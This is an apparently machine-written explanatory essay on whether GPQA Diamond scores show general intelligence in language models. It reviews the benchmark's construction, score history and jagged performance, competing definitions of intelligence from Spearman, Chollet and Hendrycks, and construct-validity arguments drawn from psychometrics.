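# Does GPQA Measure General Intelligence? What Science Benchmarks and Simple Everyday Tasks Show About AI Models

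## GPQA, everyday tasks and the meanings of general intelligence

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, published in 2023 by David Rein and seven colleagues. AI developers and the firms that check their claims use it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Most of the scores they report are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The experts who checked the Diamond questions got about 81% of them right, and the best language models (programs that reply to text with text, such as OpenAI's GPT series) now do better. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard dated 1 September 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 95.45%. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, another independent testing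 firm, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

Models of the same generation still get some very easy things wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 93% on Vals AI's leaderboard, yet its Pro version regularly missed one question in a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic problems, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When asked how to get to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned, some models recommended walking. Epoch AI adds that people also fall for the arithmetic question and that such mistakes are getting harder to find. Models also make mistakes on questions that aren't tricks. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right about half the time. People get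 about 90% on the same clocks, according to the United Nations University's summary of the report.

This pattern, in which ability is far above the human level on one task and far below it on a neighbouring one, is usually called "jagged". TinyFish (2026) traces the phrase "jagged frontier" to a 2023 Harvard study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The same article credits the Olympiad medal and the clock score to a single model, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the Stanford survey attributes the clock score only to "the top model" on that test. The two results show the best performance in the field on each task, and showing that one system is jagged would require testing it on both.

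If a person answered 95% of graduate-level questions in three sciences, we could safely assume that they could also read a clock. Developers rely on a similar inference when they describe their models. For example, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cites a GPQA Diamond score of 91.9%, along with a result on a second academic test, to demonstrate "PhD-level reasoning". Whether the inference holds for models depends partly on the test and partly on how one defines general intelligence.

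### How a language model takes a test

A tester writes a short program that sends the model one question at a time, with the four options and an instruction to reason step by step and end with a letter in a fixed format. The program finds the letter in the response and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of letters that match. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a correct letter reached through faulty chemistry earns full credit.

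Small choices in this procedure can change the score a lot. Epoch AI, which runs GPQA Diamond itself, gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and under that rule three older open models scored between 13% and 15%, well below random guessing. Their low scores reflect formatting errors at least as much as poor science. Testers also differ in whether they show the model worked examples first and in how much randomness they allow in its output. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and got 55%, plus or minus three points, and attributed the difference to settings that developers often don't report.

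The test also has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. A model with a true success rate of 95% on such questions could easily score anywhere from 92% to 98% on a new set of the same length. The ten best models on Vals AI's leaderboard score between 93.18% and 95.45%, a spread of four or five questions, so their order is very weak evidence of which is better at science.

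### What Rein and colleagues built, and for what purpose

GPQA was created for research on scalable oversight, not to measure intelligence. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, describes scalable oversight as the study of how people can supervise AI that may surpass human expertise. In an experiment, for example, someone who is not an expert in chemistry might try to answer a hard chemistry question with the help of an AI model that may be wrong or misleading. The experimenter then checks whether the person got the right answer. This works only if the experimenter knows the answer and the person can't simply look it up.

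A specialist wrote each GPQA question. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and then another specialist tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. The questions are called "Google-proof" because the answers can't simply be looked up on a web page, and a solver has to combine several pieces of advanced knowledge and reason from them. The whole project cost about $120,000, according to a post by one of GPQA's makers on a site of New York University, where much of the work took place. Experts earned close to $100 an hour on average. The post gives a rough budget of half an hour for writing a question and 15 minutes for each expert check. The outsiders, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average.

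The published set has 448 questions, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*, but the best-known human figures come from the larger pool collected before filtering. On that pool, the checking experts agreed with the question writers 65% of the time. When the team reviewed the disagreements, they found that in a quarter of them the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The outsiders scored 34%, despite having web access and bonuses. The strongest system that Rein and colleagues built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, scored 39%. At publication, then, a leading AI model was slightly ahead of clever people with a search engine and far behind specialists.

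Diamond is the subset of GPQA questions that passed a stricter filter. A question qualified if both checking experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable error. Vals AI adds that no more than one of the three outsiders could have answered correctly. That condition caps the outsiders' average on Diamond at one in three, and LabIndex gives the experts' average as 81.3%. Many leaderboards, including Artificial Analysis, print 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders beside Diamond scores, but those figures don't apply to the Diamond subset. They make the best models look 30 points ahead of the experts, when the lead on these questions is about 15 points.

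Even the 81% figure needs careful interpretation. The team chose these questions partly because the same experts had answered them correctly, which raises the figure. It is below 100% only because the filter admits questions on which one expert made a mistake. A new group of chemists might score lower, or higher if they had more time and a stronger incentive. The figure also combines experts from different fields, since chemists answered the chemistry questions and physicists the physics, while a model answers all of them. In that respect, a model that scored 81% would already be doing something that probably no individual could do.

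### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table sets the human figures beside a selection of models. All the model scores except GPT-4's are for Diamond.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | any | 25% | LabIndex |
| Skilled non-experts with the web | full pool | 34% | LabIndex |
| GPT-4 system, 2023 | GPQA | 39% | Rein and colleagues |
| Experts in the field | full pool | 65% (74% without clear slips) | NYU |
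| Experts in the field | Diamond | 81% | LabIndex |
| GPT-3.5 | Diamond | 31% | Vals AI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Diamond | 50% | Vals AI |
| o1 | Diamond | 73% | Vals AI |
| o3 | Diamond | 84% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Diamond | 92% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | Diamond | 95% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96% | Artificial Analysis |

Scores jumped between GPT-4o and o1 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 was the first model in this selection to score higher than the experts. Epoch AI's pages *GPT-5.2* and *Gemini 3 Pro* both give 97% as the best Diamond score on record, without naming the model that achieved it. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 93%, Google at 91.9% and Vals AI at 91.67%. These three measurements differ by less than 1.5 points, which is reassuring because measurements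 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by ten.

GPQA scores have little room left to rise. One of the benchmark's makers expects that some Diamond questions contain mistakes. If so, a perfect score would require matching the answer key's errors. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models because performance has saturated. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates the saturation to the winter of 2025 and thinks it is impressive that a test written before reasoning models existed lasted two years.

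Burnham makes a deliberately narrow claim about what a high GPQA score shows. Outright cheating aside, he says, a model that does well on GPQA will also do well on other self-contained, graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA. He leaves any broader conclusion to the listener. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would be able to answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had appeared when models scored around 50%. In the same conversation, Burnham says the missing piece is a "magic ingredient" that makes success at one task strong evidence of success at another. He suggests that humans have something like it. Whether GPQA measures general intelligence depends largely on whether models have it too, and psychologists have argued about the human version for more than a century.

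### A factor behind correlated scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, including subjects with little obvious in common. He explained this by a general factor, which he labelled *g*: a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *j* is

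score on *j* = λ*ⱼ* × *g* + a part specific to *j*

where λ*ⱼ*, the loading, is a number that expresses how strongly the test depends on *g*. If the specific parts have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between any two tests is just the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.54. Since a handful of loadings has to reproduce a large table of correlations, the theory can fail, which is to its credit.

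General intelligence in this sense shows up only across a population of test-takers, so one model's score on one benchmark cannot establish it. Researchers have to test many models on many benchmarks and check whether the models that lead on GPQA also lead on unrelated tasks. A high loading on the general factor would make GPQA a good indicator of it.

Under this definition, a jagged profile, with high GPQA scores and many clock errors, does not refute a general factor. Correlations depend on how models perform relative to one another, not on how well they perform in absolute terms. Suppose every model reads clocks badly, but models with higher GPQA scores read them slightly less badly. The correlation could then be strong and the general factor real, even if the best model misread half the clocks. A clock ranking that was unrelated to the GPQA ranking, or opposite to it, would count against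 the factor.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, objected to treating *g* as a thing. He pointed out that the same correlations would appear if the mind contained many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlapped, even if no single general ability affected both. We can't tell from the correlations alone which account is right. Thomson's explanation seems, if anything, more natural for AI models, because a developer with more money can add more training data of every kind at once, and scores on unrelated tests will rise together.

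Oddly, people debating "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, have mostly not drawn on this literature. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes this and gives the example of Bubeck and colleagues, who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They based their claim on the range of things one system can do, which is an entirely different kind of evidence from Spearman's.

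### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by skill. A developer with enough training data, or enough built-in knowledge of the task, can reach almost any level of performance on almost any fixed task, so the performance reflects how much data and knowledge the developer supplied. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player but can do nothing else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In his formula, the credit for a task rises with how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had met before, and falls with the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience of the task.

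By this standard, even a high GPQA score is close to uninformative, because it measures a model's skill but not the experience behind it. Nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how much graduate chemistry the training data contained or how similar it was to the GPQA questions, so we can't calculate skill relative to experience. A chemist reaches 81% after some textbooks, a few years of laboratory work and a limited number of problem sets, while a model may have been trained on most of the published literature.

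Answering Chollet's question requires tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen, and a count of how much practice the system needs. Chollet attempted this with his ARC puzzles, small problems in which the solver has to infer an unstated rule. A recent version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the actions a player takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Unlike a GPQA score, a result like this is evidence on Chollet's question, but it doesn't show how much the model had already trained on similar games.

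Chollet's definition also changes how to interpret the everyday errors. A model that fails at reading clocks may have had few useful examples of them, so the next step would be to find out how many more it needs. A child learns to read a clock over some weeks, with a toy clock and a patient adult. If a model required hundreds of thousands of labelled dials, that would count heavily against it under this definition, even if it ended up reading them perfectly.

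### Breadth across human abilities

The third meaning is closest to what people usually mean by AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used model of human abilities in intelligence testing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers: Spearman's general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical and some of the sensory abilities and group the rest under ten headings, each worth ten points out of a hundred. For each heading, they specify tasks adapted from tests for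 people. Many of these tasks are simple, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or counting the people in a picture.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
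| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, the skill a person uses to remember next week what a colleague said today. These scores are for particular models at particular dates. Several generations have followed GPT-5, so its score of 57, like GPT-4's 39% on GPQA, is now a historical result.

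Under this scheme, a higher GPQA score counts for little. Scientific knowledge is worth two of the 100 points, and the sample questions are at school or early undergraduate level, such as the net force on an object moving at constant velocity. GPT-4 already had both points. Improving from 39% to 96% on graduate-level questions would add nothing to the science score, because a well-educated adult is not expected to know the answers. The improvement might accompany gains in reasoning or mathematics, but the scheme tests those separately. For Hendrycks and colleagues, reading clocks, or at least the visual perception it requires, matters more to generality than the last 50 points on GPQA.

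The total score in this definition is open to question. The equal weights reflect a preference for breadth and are not based on any measurement. Adding the scores also lets strength in one area offset a zero in another, so a system could reach 90 with no long-term memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition more strictly, as requiring parity in every area, so that a system with uneven abilities fails whatever its total. This seems the better reading, and under it the headline percentage shows how close a system is to meeting the definition, not how much general intelligence it already has. The same paper notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also leave it unclear whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

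The other difficulty is that psychologists derived these broad abilities from human test scores, using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. A language model's abilities may not divide along the same lines. In GPT-5, retrieving facts and reading closely may be one skill, and counting objects and reading dials may be two. The list still works as a checklist of things that educated adults can do. It is much less clear that it explains what happens inside the model, or that a model that passes the task chosen for a heading has all the abilities that heading covers in a person.

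### Measuring generality instead

This disagreement has led some researchers to suggest dropping the word "intelligence". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions that are mixed together in talk of machine intelligence, and they want to keep only the first, generality. Generality is the assumption that a good system performs well across many tasks. Stability is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the others. Realism is the assumption that a hidden property, intelligence, explains the performance.

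Their formal version begins with a collection of tasks and a probability distribution *Q* that expresses how often each one comes up. A model *M* achieves some level of success *f*(*t*), between 0 and 1, on each task *t*. Its generality is its expected success on a task drawn from *Q*:

*E*(*M*) = average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

This involves no hidden quantity and no privileged list of tasks. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the point with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for the whole range of sports. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot cannot play polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The example is a bit too convenient, because Dhar and colleagues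 stipulate that no common athletic ability exists, and people plainly have one, up to a point. It still shows that one can aim at breadth without believing in a hidden quantity.

The more useful part of the proposal addresses a weakness of averages. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore order tasks by difficulty, plot success against difficulty, and measure how widely the successes are spread. They use the inverse of that spread as a second measure of generality, which is high for a model that succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly as tasks get harder. If a model could answer graduate physics questions but misread a clock, this method would reveal the irregularity, while a single average would not.

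Taken alone, though, the second measure gives odd results. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The stronger model can do all that the weaker one can and much more, but because its successes cover a wider range, the published formula gives it one eighth of the weaker model's generality. So the number makes sense only alongside some measure of how much a model can do in total.

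Difficulty is also a problem because it can differ between people and models. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources that a task takes to solve. Reading a clock is easy for a seven-year-old, but it may be among the hardest tasks for a model that converts images into numbers in its own way, with Diamond chemistry somewhere in the middle. If tasks were ranked by the resources the model needs, the jaggedness could largely disappear, although the model would still have trouble reading clocks. This suggests that "jagged" describes a model by comparison with people, and that the word may be of little use for describing the model by itself.

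Someone also has to choose *Q*, that is, which tasks come up and how often, and a generality score can be no better than that choice. GPQA doesn't help with it, because Rein and colleagues picked the questions for the gap between experts and non-experts, and no one's job consists of a random sample of such questions. Dropping realism also has a drawback that Dhar and colleagues pass over rather quickly. People who believe in a hidden general ability have a reason, perhaps a bad one, to expect a model that scores 96% on GPQA to cope with an untested task. Without that belief, and with only averages over *Q* to go on, they would have to test the task itself, or at least a fair sample of similar tasks.

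## What must be shown before a benchmark score counts as a measure

Anyone who expects a model with a high GPQA score to handle an untested task is drawing an inference from that score. Psychologists have an established way to check such inferences, which they developed in the 1950s for tests of properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a property a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct.

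In their classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support some inferences and not others, so whether GPQA is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A score of 95% may be excellent evidence that a model will answer the next graduate chemistry question correctly, but poor evidence that it could plan a week's work in a laboratory.

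Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number and the details of the study are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if further studies show that the scores also rise with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness but are unrelated to career aims or social class. Like proneness to anxiety, the "PhD-level reasoning" that Google refers to is a construct, and a GPQA score alone can't rule out rival explanations such as a very large memory for scientific facts.

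### The kinds of evidence

To provide content evidence, the tester defines the range of questions of interest and shows that the test is a fair sample of it. Criterion evidence is a correlation between the scores and some independent measure of the same test-takers, such as their later exam results. It requires no theory. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks may still use a block test because the people who do well on it turn out to be good workers.

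Often no single outcome captures what the tester wants to measure. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two more kinds of evidence for such cases. Convergent evidence shows that the scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that they don't correlate much with measures of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to mathematical reasoning in AI models. If the many mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of other abilities.

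Correlations like these can set rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects a particular ability. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that, across many models, GPQA scores correlated at 0.60 with a good test of reasoning and at 0.40 with a test of pure factual recall. (Cronbach and Meehl use these figures in an example about creativity.) Then at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation in GPQA scores would reflect reasoning, and at least 0.40² = 16% would reflect something else. The share due to reasoning would therefore lie between 36% and 84%. Even the lower limit is tentative, because the reasoning test might itself depend partly on recall. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that anyone could usually narrow such a range to a single figure.

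Discriminant evidence is especially hard to find for general intelligence, because those who believe in it expect almost every mental test to correlate with it. Researchers can still name rival explanations for a score that have little to do with intelligence, such as the amount of scientific text in the training data, skill at multiple-choice exams, or the ability to follow the required answer format. If GPQA scores tracked these more closely than they tracked success at unfamiliar tasks, the case that GPQA measures general intelligence would be much weaker.

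All of this requires a theory, or at least a sketch of one, that predicts which correlations to expect. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, a set of stated laws that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Temperature is one of their examples. The concept began with the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. People then found that a column of mercury rose and fell with that feeling, that observers agreed about its height, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physics explained why, people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch.

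Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that AI has no explicit network of this kind. General intelligence has at least three partial ones, from Spearman, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues, and they differ on what counts as evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with the word "aggressiveness". If one researcher means overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, a finding that persuades the second that a test works may persuade the first that it doesn't. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators to turn a loose "background concept" into an explicit definition, and they treat the fit between the two as part of content validity.

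### Does validity belong to the test or to its interpretation?

Samuel Messick, an American psychologist, later gathered all these kinds of evidence under construct validity and added the consequences of testing. On his view, a test-maker has to ask both what the scores reflect and what happens when people act on them. Michael Kane turned this demand into a procedure in the 1990s. To build a validity argument, whoever uses a score writes out each inference from the answers to the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones.

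Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, regardless of what anyone concludes from the scores, and a correlation is at most evidence of it. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in shoe size.

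This standard is hard to meet for AI models. Showing that GPQA measures general intelligence would require showing that models have general intelligence, that they differ in it, and that these differences cause the differences in their scores. The best evidence would come from changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the score changes. The jump in scores from GPT-4o to o1, a reasoning model, is a rough example. It suggests that some sort of reasoning contributes to GPQA scores, but the two models also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would vary only how long a single model may reason.

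Salaudeen and colleagues set the causal definition aside because it omits how people use scores to make decisions. That is a good reason if a hospital is deciding whether to buy a model, but a weaker one if the question is whether a model is generally intelligent, because that question is about the model and not how anyone uses it. In practice the two views are closer than they look, because both require saying what the score measures and in whom. Even if GPQA measures reasoning in people in the causal sense, it might not do so in models, since a model could reach from memory the same answer that a chemist reaches by reasoning. Kane's procedure can also include the causal requirement as one more assumption to defend.

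### From 188 correct letters to a decision

Suppose a model answers 188 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly (95%), and a drug company is considering letting it check chemists' synthesis plans without human review. In Kane's scheme, four inferences lead from the model's answers to that decision.

*Scoring* is the step from the model's text to the number 188. It assumes that the testing program correctly identified the letters the model chose, that the answer key is correct and that the settings of the run were reasonable. A person can check a sample of the transcripts, and specialists can re-examine the questions the model got wrong. These checks matter, since two measurements of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by ten points. But for recent models, scoring is the best supported of the four steps, because separate testers get nearly the same results.

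*Generalisation* is the step from these 198 questions to all questions of the same kind. If they were a random sample, the standard error would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, which is where the earlier range of 92% to 98% comes from. But Rein and colleagues filtered their questions and did not draw them at random from graduate science. At best, therefore, the formula covers new questions that would survive the same filter, and only if the model had not already met the old ones in training. The most direct evidence would be a fresh set, written by other specialists to the same recipe and kept private until the test.

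*Extrapolation* is a much bigger step, from multiple-choice questions to synthesis plans. A plan doesn't come with four answer options, it may contain no errors, and the fact needed to judge it may be in somebody's notebook. The company could collect criterion evidence by giving several models real plans with known errors and checking whether the models with higher GPQA scores catch more of them. If they do, the company doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Without such a study, it has to rely on the construct of chemical reasoning, and it needs evidence both that GPQA scores reflect chemical reasoning and that chemical reasoning carries over to finding errors in plans.

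*Decision* is the step from expected performance to action. Even if the company knew that the model would misjudge exactly 5% of plans, it would still have to decide whether to accept that error rate. That depends on how much harm an error could do (some wasted solvent, or an explosion), how often human checkers are wrong, and whether the model's answers indicate uncertainty, which a GPQA score doesn't record. Governments also make such decisions. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

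A good result at one step cannot make up for a missing result at a later step. Even with perfect scoring and a huge sample, the company would know no more about how the model handles synthesis plans.

### Three claims about the same score

The evidence needed to support a claim based on a benchmark score depends on how far the claim goes beyond the score. Salaudeen and colleagues show this with GPQA by taking three increasingly strong claims and assessing the evidence for each in Rein and colleagues' original paper. Besides content, criterion and construct validity, they consider external validity (whether a result holds in other settings) and consequences.

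Their weakest claim is that models can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find the evidence reasonable on every count except consequences, where they advise caution because people may mistake a high score for real expertise. Construct validity hardly matters here, since the claim is only about a success rate, not a hidden property. Their verdict seems right, though one of their reasons is doubtful. They count the experts' accuracy as an external criterion, but a criterion in Cronbach and Meehl's sense is a second measure of the same test-takers. The experts' accuracy shows that the questions separate trained people from untrained ones, but not that a model with more right answers is better at anything else.

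A stronger claim is that the model reasons well in science. The closest claim Salaudeen and colleagues examine is that models can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields generally. They advise caution about its content, criterion and construct validity. GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, has no open-ended questions, and may reward recognising an answer more than working one out. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for comparisons with independent assessments, such as written exams, oral defences and research proposals.

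A claim that a model "reasons" also needs evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people as they work through a test. If students fail a mathematics test mainly because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't show that they are weak at mathematics. An evaluator can check a model in a similar way by reading its working, removing the answer options, or changing a detail that should change the answer. If the model still gives the old answer after such a change, it was probably recalling the question rather than reasoning about it.

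The claim that the model is generally intelligent goes further than the strongest claim on their list, which is that models have general reasoning abilities. Even that claim has large gaps in its evidence. The original GPQA paper does not separate reasoning from memorisation, and it reports no correlations with tests built to measure reasoning. It also does not report how high scorers do at logic puzzles, proofs or legal arguments. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparisons with the reasoning sections of admissions tests such as the LSAT, which American law schools use. Even good results there would leave most of general intelligence untested. Spearman's version requires results from many models on many dissimilar tasks. Chollet's requires a measure of how much practice each model needed, and that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires separate tests of memory, vision and the other abilities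 it includes. Koyejo (2025), in *From Measurement to Meaning*, gives announcements of general intelligence based on graduate-level exam questions as an example of a grand claim with narrow support.

Salaudeen and colleagues repeatedly list the gap between AI and human experts as a strength, because it discouraged inflated claims. That part of their assessment is weaker now that the best models outscore the experts, because the scores now encourage such claims.

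### How often benchmark makers supply such evidence

Few benchmarks come with an argument this complete. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189. An AI model screened those, then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

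The reviewers found a definition of the thing measured in 78.2% of the articles. They judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. Only 16.0% of the articles compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers tell a real lead from luck. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and about a third compared the models with people. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

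These percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed independently, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, because the conference papers it covers have at least been through referees. *Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, still finds that AI evaluators pay limited attention to construct validity.

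In the supplement, however, the reviewers recorded that benchmark makers' claims stayed within the scope of their own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. If that is right, much of the exaggeration must come later, when other people quote the scores. GPQA fits this pattern, since its makers wanted a tool for research on oversight and developers turned it into a sign of PhD-level reasoning.

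Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | What it asks of the makers | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the benchmark covers, what it leaves out and what its parts are | Clear, but mixes reading comprehension with logic |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills, such as following a format | Also requires arithmetic; needs a built-in remedy |
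| Use representative tasks | Sample the whole range of tasks | Varied; reworded questions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what came from older tests and what changed | New questions, so no problem |
| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks and hold some questions back | Needs held-back questions; models do worse on similar new ones |
| Compare models statistically | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, several runs, spread reported |
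| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the intended skill | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Explain how definition, tasks, scoring and real uses connect | Compared with older tests; link to wider reasoning unclear |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its validity becomes doubtful when people use it to measure logical reasoning. The pattern is much the same with GPQA. A benchmark could satisfy all eight recommendations and we could still learn little from it about general intelligence, because the recommendations concern whatever phenomenon its makers chose to measure, which may be narrow.

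In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had already argued more sweepingly that no dataset can adequately represent a general capability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper compares the museum to two famous benchmarks, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated ImageNet as a measure of general ability in vision, and GLUE as a measure of general ability in language. The tasks in such a measure should come from a theory of the ability or from some systematic selection, but Raji and colleagues found that both benchmarks were collections of whatever had been easy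 to obtain.

Their complaint about selection is convincing, but their conclusion is too strong. A finite sample can represent a much larger population. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country of fifty million because the pollster knows what the population is and has a rule for sampling from it. The makers of "general" benchmarks have not defined a population of tasks or a rule for sampling from it, and this matters more than the finite number of questions. GPQA, which is more recent than the criticism, partly escapes it because Rein and colleagues had a clear principle for choosing questions, although that principle had nothing to do with generality.

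### Why odd questions can work for people

A defender of GPQA might reply that intelligence tests for people do not resemble real-world tasks either. People taking them copy patterns with coloured blocks or repeat strings of digits backwards, which hardly anyone does for a living, yet their scores predict success at school and at work. On this view, it is unfair to demand that GPQA resemble the tasks for which it is supposed to be evidence.

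The defender is right that a test doesn't have to resemble what it predicts, but psychologists needed more than the questions themselves to accept intelligence tests. According to Cronbach and Meehl, Alfred Binet's early scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Without that agreement, psychologists would have discarded it, as they had discarded reaction time. Evidence for the test then accumulated until it outweighed the teachers' judgments. If three teachers now complain that a child with an IQ of 135 is stupid, psychologists keep trusting the test and look for another explanation, such as poor study skills.

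All of this evidence comes from people. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute "of people". Block-pattern scores correlate with school results among children who have broadly similar senses and schooling and who have never practised the test. Such children have few ways to do well with the blocks other than being good at working things out. Likewise, people who do well on graduate science questions can also read clocks and follow directions, because it is hard to get through a doctorate otherwise. Training doesn't guarantee that a model with one of these abilities also has the others.

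The inference can fail even among people. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' intellectual work at school as well as their scores, but it is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. A model's training resembles a very long course of coaching whose contents outsiders can't inspect. Some of it surely improves performance far beyond the test, and some may improve little except the score. We can't use evidence from people to determine how much there is of each, because no person has ever prepared for an exam in this way.

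Models may still have a comparable general ability, but the evidence for it has to come from tests of models. Researchers may have to repeat those tests as training methods change, because a correlation among 2024 models may not hold among 2026 models. Saturation makes this harder, because the best models' GPQA scores now vary too little to show whether they correlate with anything else.

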